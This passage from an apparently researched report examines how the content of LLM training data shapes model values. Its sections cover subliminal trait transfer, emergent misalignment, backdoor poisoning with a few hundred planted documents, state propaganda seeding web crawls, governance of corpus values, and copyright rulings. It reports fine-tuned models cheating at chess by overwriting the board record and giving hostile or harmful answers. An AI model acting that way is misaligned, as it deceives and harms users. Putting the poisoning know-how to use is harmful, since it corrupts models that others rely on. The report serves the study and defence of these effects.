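Audits of these newer filters are scarce. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's and two others that rely on a language model's judgement, and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American Language. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic model, says its version of the educational classifier was about 70% accurate and describes this as comparable to the English original. The classifier kept about a fifth of the text. The report also shows a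 high-quality Arabic article that one of C4's rules would have rejected.

### Measuring the politics of a corpus

Word counts are weak evidence of a corpus's values. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that "man" is the most common gender term in FineWeb and "christian" the most common term for a religion, but a page that mentions Christians may defend or attack them.

Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify samples from six training datasets, with 145,000 to 474,000 documents in each sample. They left out collections of code and mathematics.

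| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (used for Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (used for Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The direction of the lean is more certain than its size. In a test, the classifier identified 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so the table may understate the imbalance. False alarms are also a problem because about 94% of the pretraining documents counted as neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled 2% of neutral documents as political, nearly a third of the documents it called political in the main Olmo 3 corpus would be mistakes. A separate check, based on the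 known leanings of news websites instead of a classifier, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning material in the three corpora it covered.

Different curation methods seem to have made little difference. The four pretraining and midtraining datasets all leaned the same way on the eight policy issues, although some leaned further on foreign and economic policy. The post-training data contained a smaller share of political text, but that text was more lopsided. A developer worried about political balance might therefore start with the example conversations in the post-training data, which are also far easier to read and correct.

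Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the data with the models' own answers to political statements. Across the eight issues, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because the pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96. A model's opinions would therefore probably resemble those in a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as closely as those in its own training data. The researchers say the correlation doesn't show that altering the data would change a model's stance. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on corpora with different political mixtures.

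## Can harmless-looking text pass on bad values?

Even a classifier that recognised moral content perfectly would miss some of the text that changes how a model behaves. Researchers have passed a preference for owls, and even malicious behaviour, from one model to another through lists of numbers. Others have made a model produce hostile statements about people by training it on faulty computer code. To prevent such effects, a curator has to check a text's source as well as its content. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a small dataset), and only part of that evidence applies to pretraining.

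### Subliminal learning

Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others reported that a student can pick up traits of its teacher that never appear in the training text, which they named subliminal learning. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
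3. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. They train the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers and ask for its favorite animal.

When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favorite named the same one 12% of the time. Computer code also transmitted the preference. When the teacher was misaligned, its student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

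One critic, quoted in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, suspected that the filter had missed some references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at telling which ones go with a trait. The effect also occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, whereas a hidden reference to owls should have affected other models too.

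Cloud and others proved a theorem that helps to explain this. According to the restatement in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the two models start out identical and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change Δ in its parameters. Its output on any prompt then shifts by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how strongly each parameter affects the output. Training the student to reduce the squared gap between the two outputs moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that move and Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the prompt is about. If the student started from different parameters,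 it would have a different J, and the overlap could be negative.

The theorem doesn't cover the owl teacher, which was an ordinary GPT-4.1 given an instruction, with its parameters unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar push. When they cancelled the push while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Traits that this kind of push could not produce, like a love of raccoons in one model, did not transfer.

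### How robust is the effect?

Replications have found that the effect is real but fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. When they trained and tested a student of a teacher that favored wolves with Qwen's standard system prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. When they left that prompt out of the test, the rate fell to 13%. When they trained and tested with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the rate rose to 98%. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters.

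Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. They also found that a shared origin isn't necessary, though it matters a lot. Of the students that learned from a copy of themselves, 97% became more likely to name the animal than any control student, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students became more likely to name the animal than any control student, and the median gain was less than one point.

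Traits more worrying than a favorite animal can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another student learned to answer in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name, but never when it contained a man's. Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. But a skill at counting letters transferred through ordinary written answers to unrelated questions, raising accuracy from 27% to 60%.

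Several defences appeared in 2026. Egan and colleagues train copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher and compare how the parameters change. Each dataset requires different skills, so a change that appears equally in every copy may encode a hidden trait. Exaggerating that change makes the model talk about the trait, and removing it suppresses the trait with little loss of ability. The method doesn't require knowing the trait beforehand, but the researchers tested it only on animal preferences, and it always finds a common change, even when there is no hidden trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a way to recover a written description of a hidden trait from the training data.

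### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Tice and colleagues later failed to prevent this effect, called emergent misalignment, with their aligned documents. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and others had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a fairer figure of 6%, based on 48 questions chosen in advance.

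Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after a model had learned to write the insecure code. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. When a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model at once, it was largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

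The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model has already learned. A programmer who hands over unsafe code without saying so is acting maliciously, and the model may learn the malice along with the code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that pushes it towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated this pattern most strongly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews another proposal, that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than a narrow fault.

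In a control experiment, Betley and others kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The broad misalignment almost vanished. The model apparently learned from what the code implied about its author, and a harmless purpose changed that implication.

The protection is incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the test with questions worded like the training data and found that some misalignment returned in GPT-4.1, though hardly any in GPT-4o. Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness:

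| Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | Near zero |
| Insecure code with a stated harmless purpose (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation (GPT-4.1) | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |

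Some developers, including Anthropic, use a related defense called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behavior looks expected. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that had led a model to give its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The behavior almost disappeared in most of their models, but repeating the instruction after training brought it back nearly every time.

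### Poisoning

The original owl and insecure-code experiments used training sets made up entirely of the troublesome data. Poisoning, which means planting text to change a model, can work with very little. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of poisoning in pretraining, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular cue. A few hundred documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

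If an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents however large the corpus is, a filter has to catch almost every bad document. Suppose again that a billion documents include 5 million unwanted ones. A filter that caught 99.99% of them would still leave 500, and a few hundred can be enough if they all teach the same thing. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models safer.

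However, the planted behavior, writing gibberish, was very simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive post-training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences between rival companies, and their larger models kept less than 15% of the effect after learning to follow instructions. Changing a model's general values probably takes far more text. For comparison, Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents made up about 1% of all tokens.

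### From content to provenance

Cloud and others found that a file of numbers written by a GPT-4.1 model with a preference for owls passes that preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 trained on it, but not to a Qwen model. A filter that reads only the text must treat the file the same way in both cases, so it cannot be right for both. The curator also needs to know which model wrote the text and whether that model shares an origin with the one being trained.

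The record has to include the teacher's instructions and any further training as well as its name, because GPT-4.1 has the same name with and without the instruction to love owls. Even testing the teacher's preferences may not show how much of them it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to like bears using synthetic documents. Teachers were about equally fond of bears whether each document stated the preference at the start or the end, but they passed on much less of it when it came at the start. The researchers conclude that one must examine the teacher's own training data, so the record has to cover that data too.

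Dataset records need to show how examples were selected as well as who wrote them, because checking authorship alone would miss a bias introduced by selection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* discusses a method in which a model with a hidden bias scores existing pairs of better and worse answers, and the curator keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Training on those pairs strengthens the bias even in models unrelated to the one that did the scoring.

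The insecure-code experiment shows that the purpose of a text also matters. Training on the same code had different effects depending on the request that came before it, so a curator who kept the code but discarded the request would lose the evidence that the code was harmless.

Human authors share no parameters with a model, so the explanation of subliminal learning gives no reason to expect a novelist's private vices to pass to the model through an innocent story. The main reason to know who wrote a text is that someone may have planted it deliberately. A few hundred planted documents are hard to find by reading, but they may share a source. A web address helps only partly, because it identifies the site but not everyone who posted there, and campaigns that publish text for models to learn from can exploit this gap.

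Testing the finished model is necessary because no record shows whether a teacher has a bad trait, but provenance records make the tests more useful by showing developers where to look. The model trained on fish recipes passed the ordinary tests, and only someone who knew about the recipes would have thought to ask it about a fishing trip. Egan and colleagues' defence also depends on knowing that several datasets came from one teacher.

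### How far do the results apply to pretraining?

The poisoning result applies most directly, because Souly and colleagues trained their models from scratch. It is still unknown how much of a planted behavior survives in a finished assistant.

Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern in ordinary pretraining. A model that starts from random parameters rarely shares an origin with the models whose text it trains on, and the web mixes the output of many models with human writing. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples from a single teacher. Tang and colleagues also tested models saved at different points in pretraining and found that their ability to pick up a preference from numbers stayed weak at first and rose sharply later. The risk is greater in midtraining and post-training, especially when a developer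 trains a model on text written by another version of the same model.

The evidence on emergent misalignment is harder to interpret. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the patterns behind it. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and a lot of mockery. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. The rate reached 10.4% after fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote based on the same pages, compared with 4.0% when it used random pages.

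This suggests that the pages' subject matters but that training on text about villains isn't enough. The difference may come from the question-and-answer form or from some property of model-written text, and the experiment doesn't show which. It also started with finished assistants, so it doesn't show what the pages do during pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining mixture in a small artificial setting. The mixture had little effect on how far misalignment spread from an easy task, but some effect when the task was hard.

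On present evidence, the case for detailed provenance records is strongest for the synthetic documents and example conversations used late in training. These records should also be the easiest to keep, since the developer often generates the text and can log the model, instructions and selection rule at the time.

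## Who chooses the moral content of a corpus, and who should?

Good provenance records would show who shaped a corpus, but not whether those people had any right to do so. The people now making these choices are a few developers, the small groups that publish web crawls and filters, and increasingly outsiders who write text in the hope that models will learn from it. The four main proposals for who should decide are nobody, the developers, the affected communities, and each nation or culture for itself.

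### Who chooses now

When Baack (2024) studied Common Crawl in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, it was a small Californian non-profit with a handful of people. Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded it in 2007 and had financed and chaired it since. Its archive supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

Common Crawl archives only part of the web and gives priority to sites near the core of the web's network of links, as measured by harmonic centrality. A site's score is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links it takes to get from the other site to this one. A thousand other sites add 1,000 to the score if they are each one link away, and 500 if they are two links away. A forum that few people link to may therefore never reach a corpus, whatever its members write.

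Developers then filter the crawl, and many reuse one of a few existing filtered versions. The filter for Pile-CC, for example, favored pages resembling those that Reddit users had upvoted, so those users unknowingly helped decide what later models were trained on.

### Writing for the crawlers

Anyone who can publish text can try to influence a corpus. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron Silverbook presents 5,000 AI-written novels that retell familiar plots with a kind and helpful AI. He then planned a billion tokens of stories about a benevolent being that obeys Anthropic's constitution under pressure. Researchers would train a model on these stories and then tell the model that it was this being. Silverbook didn't really expect this to work but thought it cheap enough to try. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he describes a $5,000 donation as a small part of the cost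 of generating the text. His doubts look justified, since Tice and colleagues found that two similar collections of stories did much worse than documents tailored to their test.

Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) and Sentient Futures, two groups concerned with non-human welfare, run *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, a website that turns a visitor's prompt into a story about AI systems protecting animals or digital minds. The site offers $5,000 in prizes for the highest-scoring pieces. The score measures how strongly a text activates patterns associated with compassion inside a small Llama model. The groups plan to offer the collection to AI companies for midtraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), who work on the CaML project, report that a model trained on a small set of synthetic documents scored 77% on their animal-welfare benchmark, while one trained on example conversations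 scored 40%.

Even a benevolent project like this favors some moral views over others. According to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, almost all models scored lower when concern for animals conflicted with cultural or religious practices, and many put the practices first. An animal advocate may consider that a defect, while someone whose community practices ritual slaughter may consider it proper respect.

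States have far more resources. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an estimate in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl for November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

A model doesn't necessarily learn from every page in the archive. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the opening sentences of known articles. The model completed one almost word for word, a Russian state outlet's false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Many pages from a Chinese network were archived empty because their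 text loads through scripts that the crawler doesn't run. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the test couldn't show whether Pravda has influenced any model. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda will "almost certainly" skew future answers goes beyond this evidence.

Tests of chatbots are also inconclusive. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that only 5% of 416 answers supported such claims and 8% cited a Pravda site, almost always in reply to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. These chatbots can search the web, so a citation may come from a search rather than from training.

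Developers can refuse CaML's texts more easily than Pravda's. CaML plans to hand its texts over openly, so a developer can read a sample and decline. A developer that trains on a general crawl may take in Pravda articles without knowing it.

### Keep the web's own mixture

With so many groups trying to influence the corpus, one response is that nobody should choose. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2026), writes that its dataset should be "representative of the open web" in language, community and culture. Elbaz had earlier spoken of creating a "neutral data company", and Baack sees Common Crawl as another attempt at one.

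Any deliberate selection of training data favors somebody's morality, usually the curator's. The mix of moral views on the web comes from billions of decisions to write and link, most of them by people who weren't thinking about AI. A developer that trains on that mix unchanged can't easily be accused of promoting its own opinions. The model also learns what people believe, including views the developer disapproves of.

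*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a huge corpus can still represent a narrow group of people. Young people and people in rich countries are overrepresented online. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and other surveys found that at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off popular sites. Older people who write blogs against ageism attract few links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Filters then remove more of what these underrepresented groups write.

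Governments also contribute to the imbalance. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of an open dataset derived from Common Crawl with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of such sites would miss most of them.

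The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,400 scripted articles. When they asked it in Chinese about China's politics, its answers were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional but warn that states now have a reason to pursue it.

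Supporters of the web's mixture can answer that these are faults in the sample, which a better sample would fix. Skrenta says that Common Crawl is working on languages that large datasets often neglect. But someone must then decide what the sample should represent. A corpus that weighted languages by their number of speakers would differ greatly from one that weighted every web page equally, yet either could be called representative. Developers also have to filter the crawl, because it contains spam, abuse and many duplicates. The proposal works better as a presumption that curators should leave text alone unless they can give a reason for changing it.

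### What people write and what is right

Even a perfectly representative corpus would record only what people write. This differs from what they think, since people write more about quarrels than about uneventful kindness, and it also differs from what is right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, concentrates on the second difference. Studying what people do or believe can't establish what they ought to do, because they may be mistaken. People want things that hurt them, and some want to hurt others. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to expect too little, so a corpus from an unjust society may contain few complaints from the people that society treats worst.

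Training a model on examples of good conduct still requires someone to decide whose conduct counts and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. Gabriel concludes that value alignment "cannot be solved by inference from large bodies of human-generated data" alone.

Described morality is still useful, because a model has to learn moral concepts from somewhere and the web also contains criticism of the prejudices found there. A developer could keep the web's mixture in pretraining and use post-training to favor the better parts, but then whoever writes the post-training data decides which parts are better.

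Gabriel adds that knowing the true morality wouldn't settle the matter either. Reasonable people would still disagree, and building one doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on the rest. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles, and considers three:

- an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different religions and philosophies each accept for their own reasons
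- a veil of ignorance, meaning principles that people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society
- democratic decision, through voting and public discussion

He was writing about the principles that govern AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to a corpus chosen to teach those principles.

### Let developers choose and publish their principles

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company publishes and uses in training, is the clearest example of this approach. Young's proposal to score every document against written principles would extend the idea to the whole corpus.

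Developers already make these choices, so a published standard at least lets others see and criticise them. Developers can also test what a change to the corpus does and correct it in the next model. Customers and courts know whom to blame. Bender and colleagues support part of this case, though they do not argue that companies should decide alone. They want curators to decide carefully what to include, instead of collecting everything and trying to remove the worst, and to collect only as much as they can document.

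The main objection is that publishing a principle doesn't give anyone a say in it. A farmer in Malawi may use a model whose values a few hundred people in California chose, and reading those values online gives her no power over them. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 sets of AI principles, in which companies had written the largest share and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The documents often used the same words, such as "fairness", to mean different things.

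Developers could reply by using only the principles with the widest support. Gabriel's best candidate is human rights, for which philosophers have found justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He notes that rights against being harmed have broad support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. For a corpus, a right not to be tortured would justify labelling a page that promotes torture, but a curator couldn't use it to decide how much writing for and against divorce to include.

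Another reply is that dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor. But switching helps only if competitors differ, and many start from the same web crawl and the same few filters.

### Let the affected communities choose

BigScience, a research workshop that ran for a year from 2021, tried to give speakers of each language control over their part of a large corpus. Its organisers, Jernite, Pai and colleagues, describe the workshop in *Social Context of LLMs* (2022).

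The data groups first wrote a statement of values, which included consent, fair reward and giving local knowledge precedence in local decisions. They then held events with regional organisations, such as Masakhane for African languages, where participants listed newspapers, books, websites and datasets worth including. Native speakers tested filters on text in their own language and chose the settings, so that rules designed for English wouldn't damage the text. The resulting corpus drew on about 250 sources in 46 languages, with some Arabic texts dating from the 13th century.

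BigScience also proposed that a local host, from the same region or culture as the people who supplied the text, should store the data and decide who could use it and for what. The host would also act on legitimate requests to remove material. The organisers rejected the assumption that an inclusive corpus must be free for anyone to copy, because that requirement would exclude communities that want to take part without giving up control.

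The organisers acknowledged that they included a language only if enough of its speakers volunteered, and that the corpus favored the varieties with the most digital text. The project also added a filtered web crawl. According to Baack, leaving it out would have made the model hard to compare with others.

Volunteers at a workshop are not the same as a community, and it isn't obvious who may speak for one, because a language's speakers include believers and atheists, landlords and tenants. BigScience mostly avoided this difficulty because its participants chose sources and filter settings rather than voting on which moral views to include. A dispute about which personal details to redact still strained its effort to decide by consensus.

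Voting would not always produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups must decide whether to keep, label or remove an archive of old sermons:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Keep | Label | Remove |
| Group B | Label | Remove | Keep |
| Group C | Remove | Keep | Label |

Two groups prefer keeping the sermons to labelling them, two prefer labelling to removing, and two prefer removing to keeping. Each option loses a vote against one of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes. The Marquis de Condorcet identified this paradox in the 18th century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

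Gabriel accepts these results but follows the economist Amartya Sen in thinking they don't rule out workable procedures. States make laws by imperfect votes, and people accept many laws they voted against because they took part in the process. A company's private decision lacks that kind of legitimacy. The harder problem is probably the work involved, since the organisers of BigScience say that even 250 sources took significant human effort. The idea still has supporters. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) reports that Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025, is building a marketplace for AI data around community ownership and consent.

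### Build many corpora

If people can't agree on one corpus, they could build several, each reflecting a nation, religion or culture. Gabriel takes an argument for this from the political philosopher John Rawls, though he endorses it only in part. The argument is that people who live under principles their own society accepts have not had a stranger's values imposed on them. Having several corpora also gives some protection against error, since a mistake in one wouldn't reach every model.

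Gabriel gives three reasons why this approach has limits. First, some societies widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't give a ruler the right to decide how people there use AI. Second, groups with decent but different moralities have often fought, and separate AI systems might deepen their divisions. Third, AI may be too global a technology to divide neatly by country.

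Waight and colleagues found evidence for the first worry in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's media, the more favorably commercial models described its government when asked in its language. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with their training experiment. A national corpus drawn from a controlled press would probably reflect the government's views more than the nation's, even if no law prescribed its contents.

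One answer is to let communities smaller than states build their own corpora, and to require every corpus to respect basic human rights. A Catholic university and a secular publisher could then each assemble a corpus, and users could move between the resulting models. This does not settle the hardest cases, such as a community whose corpus teaches that women should not hold office. That view is contrary to human rights law, but a rule strict enough to exclude it would also exclude a good deal of scripture.

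### When moral views change

A corpus reflects the time when people assembled it, whoever chooses its content. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note a long-standing concern that technology can lock in values and relations of authority. Bender and colleagues call this danger in language models "value-lock". Social movements change how people describe the world, and a model trained beforehand keeps the older descriptions. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered new police shootings faster and went back to write about earlier ones. A model trained on an older copy would have missed both changes. Even newer data may leave out movements that the media ignore.

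Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier generations accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same without noticing. This counts against all four proposals. A fair vote or a representative sample of newspapers in 1800 might have endorsed slavery.

In 2021, Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. Developers now replace their leading models much more often, and Common Crawl keeps adding new pages. But old judgments can still determine which pages a new model is trained on. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu was trained to imitate Llama 3's ratings of educational value, and it would apply the same standard to pages written ten years from now.

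CaML's *Our Research* suggests teaching models that they may be wrong and need to understand more, although the group also promotes particular values. Curators could include minority moral arguments, since the views that later generations adopt often start out unpopular. An 1800 corpus that included abolitionist pamphlets would at least have contained the case against slavery. Curators could also keep the text they reject and record their reasons, so that their successors can restore it if those reasons later seem wrong.

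## How do copyright, privacy and criminal law restrict the choice of text?

Copyright, privacy and criminal law restrict which text anyone can include in a corpus. A newspaper owns its advice column about a friend's unfaithful husband and may object to a developer copying it. The reader's letter in the column may also reveal the private life of a couple whom neighbours could identify. Both problems arise even if the advice is good. Criminal law makes it an offence even to possess certain material.

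These laws can influence the values of AI models if the text they make risky to use differs in moral character from other text. Legislators did not write them for that purpose.

### Fair use in the United States

American law allows copying without permission when the use is "fair". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original.

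Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use. He called it "quintessentially transformative", according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'*. He also approved of Anthropic buying printed books and scanning them. But he held that it was not fair use for the company to download millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, so no appeal court will review his reasoning in that case.

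Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but disagreed with Alsup about competition from AI-written text. Alsup had compared the authors' worry to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought that models could "flood the market" and weaken the incentive to write, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. He thought training would often be unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of such harm. The ruling did not settle a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them through a file-sharing network. *AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026) lists a trial on the remaining issues in its table of decisions.

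The first appeal ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judgments. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with good and bad answers, and based many of the questions on headnotes. A lower court found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

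The Third Circuit, a federal appeal court in Philadelphia, agreed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), it held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that the use wasn't fair, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross argued that it had only trained on the headnotes and never showed them to users. The court regarded training as an intermediate step and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports.

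The court noted that Ross's system did not generate new text, so its ruling doesn't decide whether training a chatbot is fair use. The ruling also binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit's region, and the main chatbot cases are in New York and California. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by newspapers and authors. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6, 2026. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government has sided with the developers. In California, Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on October 21 about Anthropic's use of song lyrics but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At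 another hearing she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

For a curator, these rulings make the origin of a copy as important as its content. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer who wants to train a model on a modern novel about betrayal can buy and scan the book, but can't safely take the same text from a pirate site. Buying books is slow and expensive, which favours rich companies over universities. Chhabria thought AI-written books could badly damage the market for ordinary romance and spy novels. If other judges agree, popular fiction, with its heroes and villains, could become riskier to train on than writing that AI is less likely to displace.

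### The European opt-out

The European Union has no general fair-use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (analysing text or other data by computer). Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access copy works for mining for any purpose, unless the owner has opted out. For works on the web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

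Legislators agreed on the directive before chatbots became popular, and lawyers still dispute whether the exceptions cover the training of generative models at all, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. Courts have so far decided narrower questions:

| Case | Court and date | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Kneschke v. LAION | Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | A non-profit could copy a photograph while building an image dataset. The picture agency's website banned automated copying in ordinary prose, which did not count as a machine-readable opt-out in 2021. |
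| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Models that could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs contained copies of them, and the mining exception did not cover those copies. |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court in London, November 2025 | An image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. |

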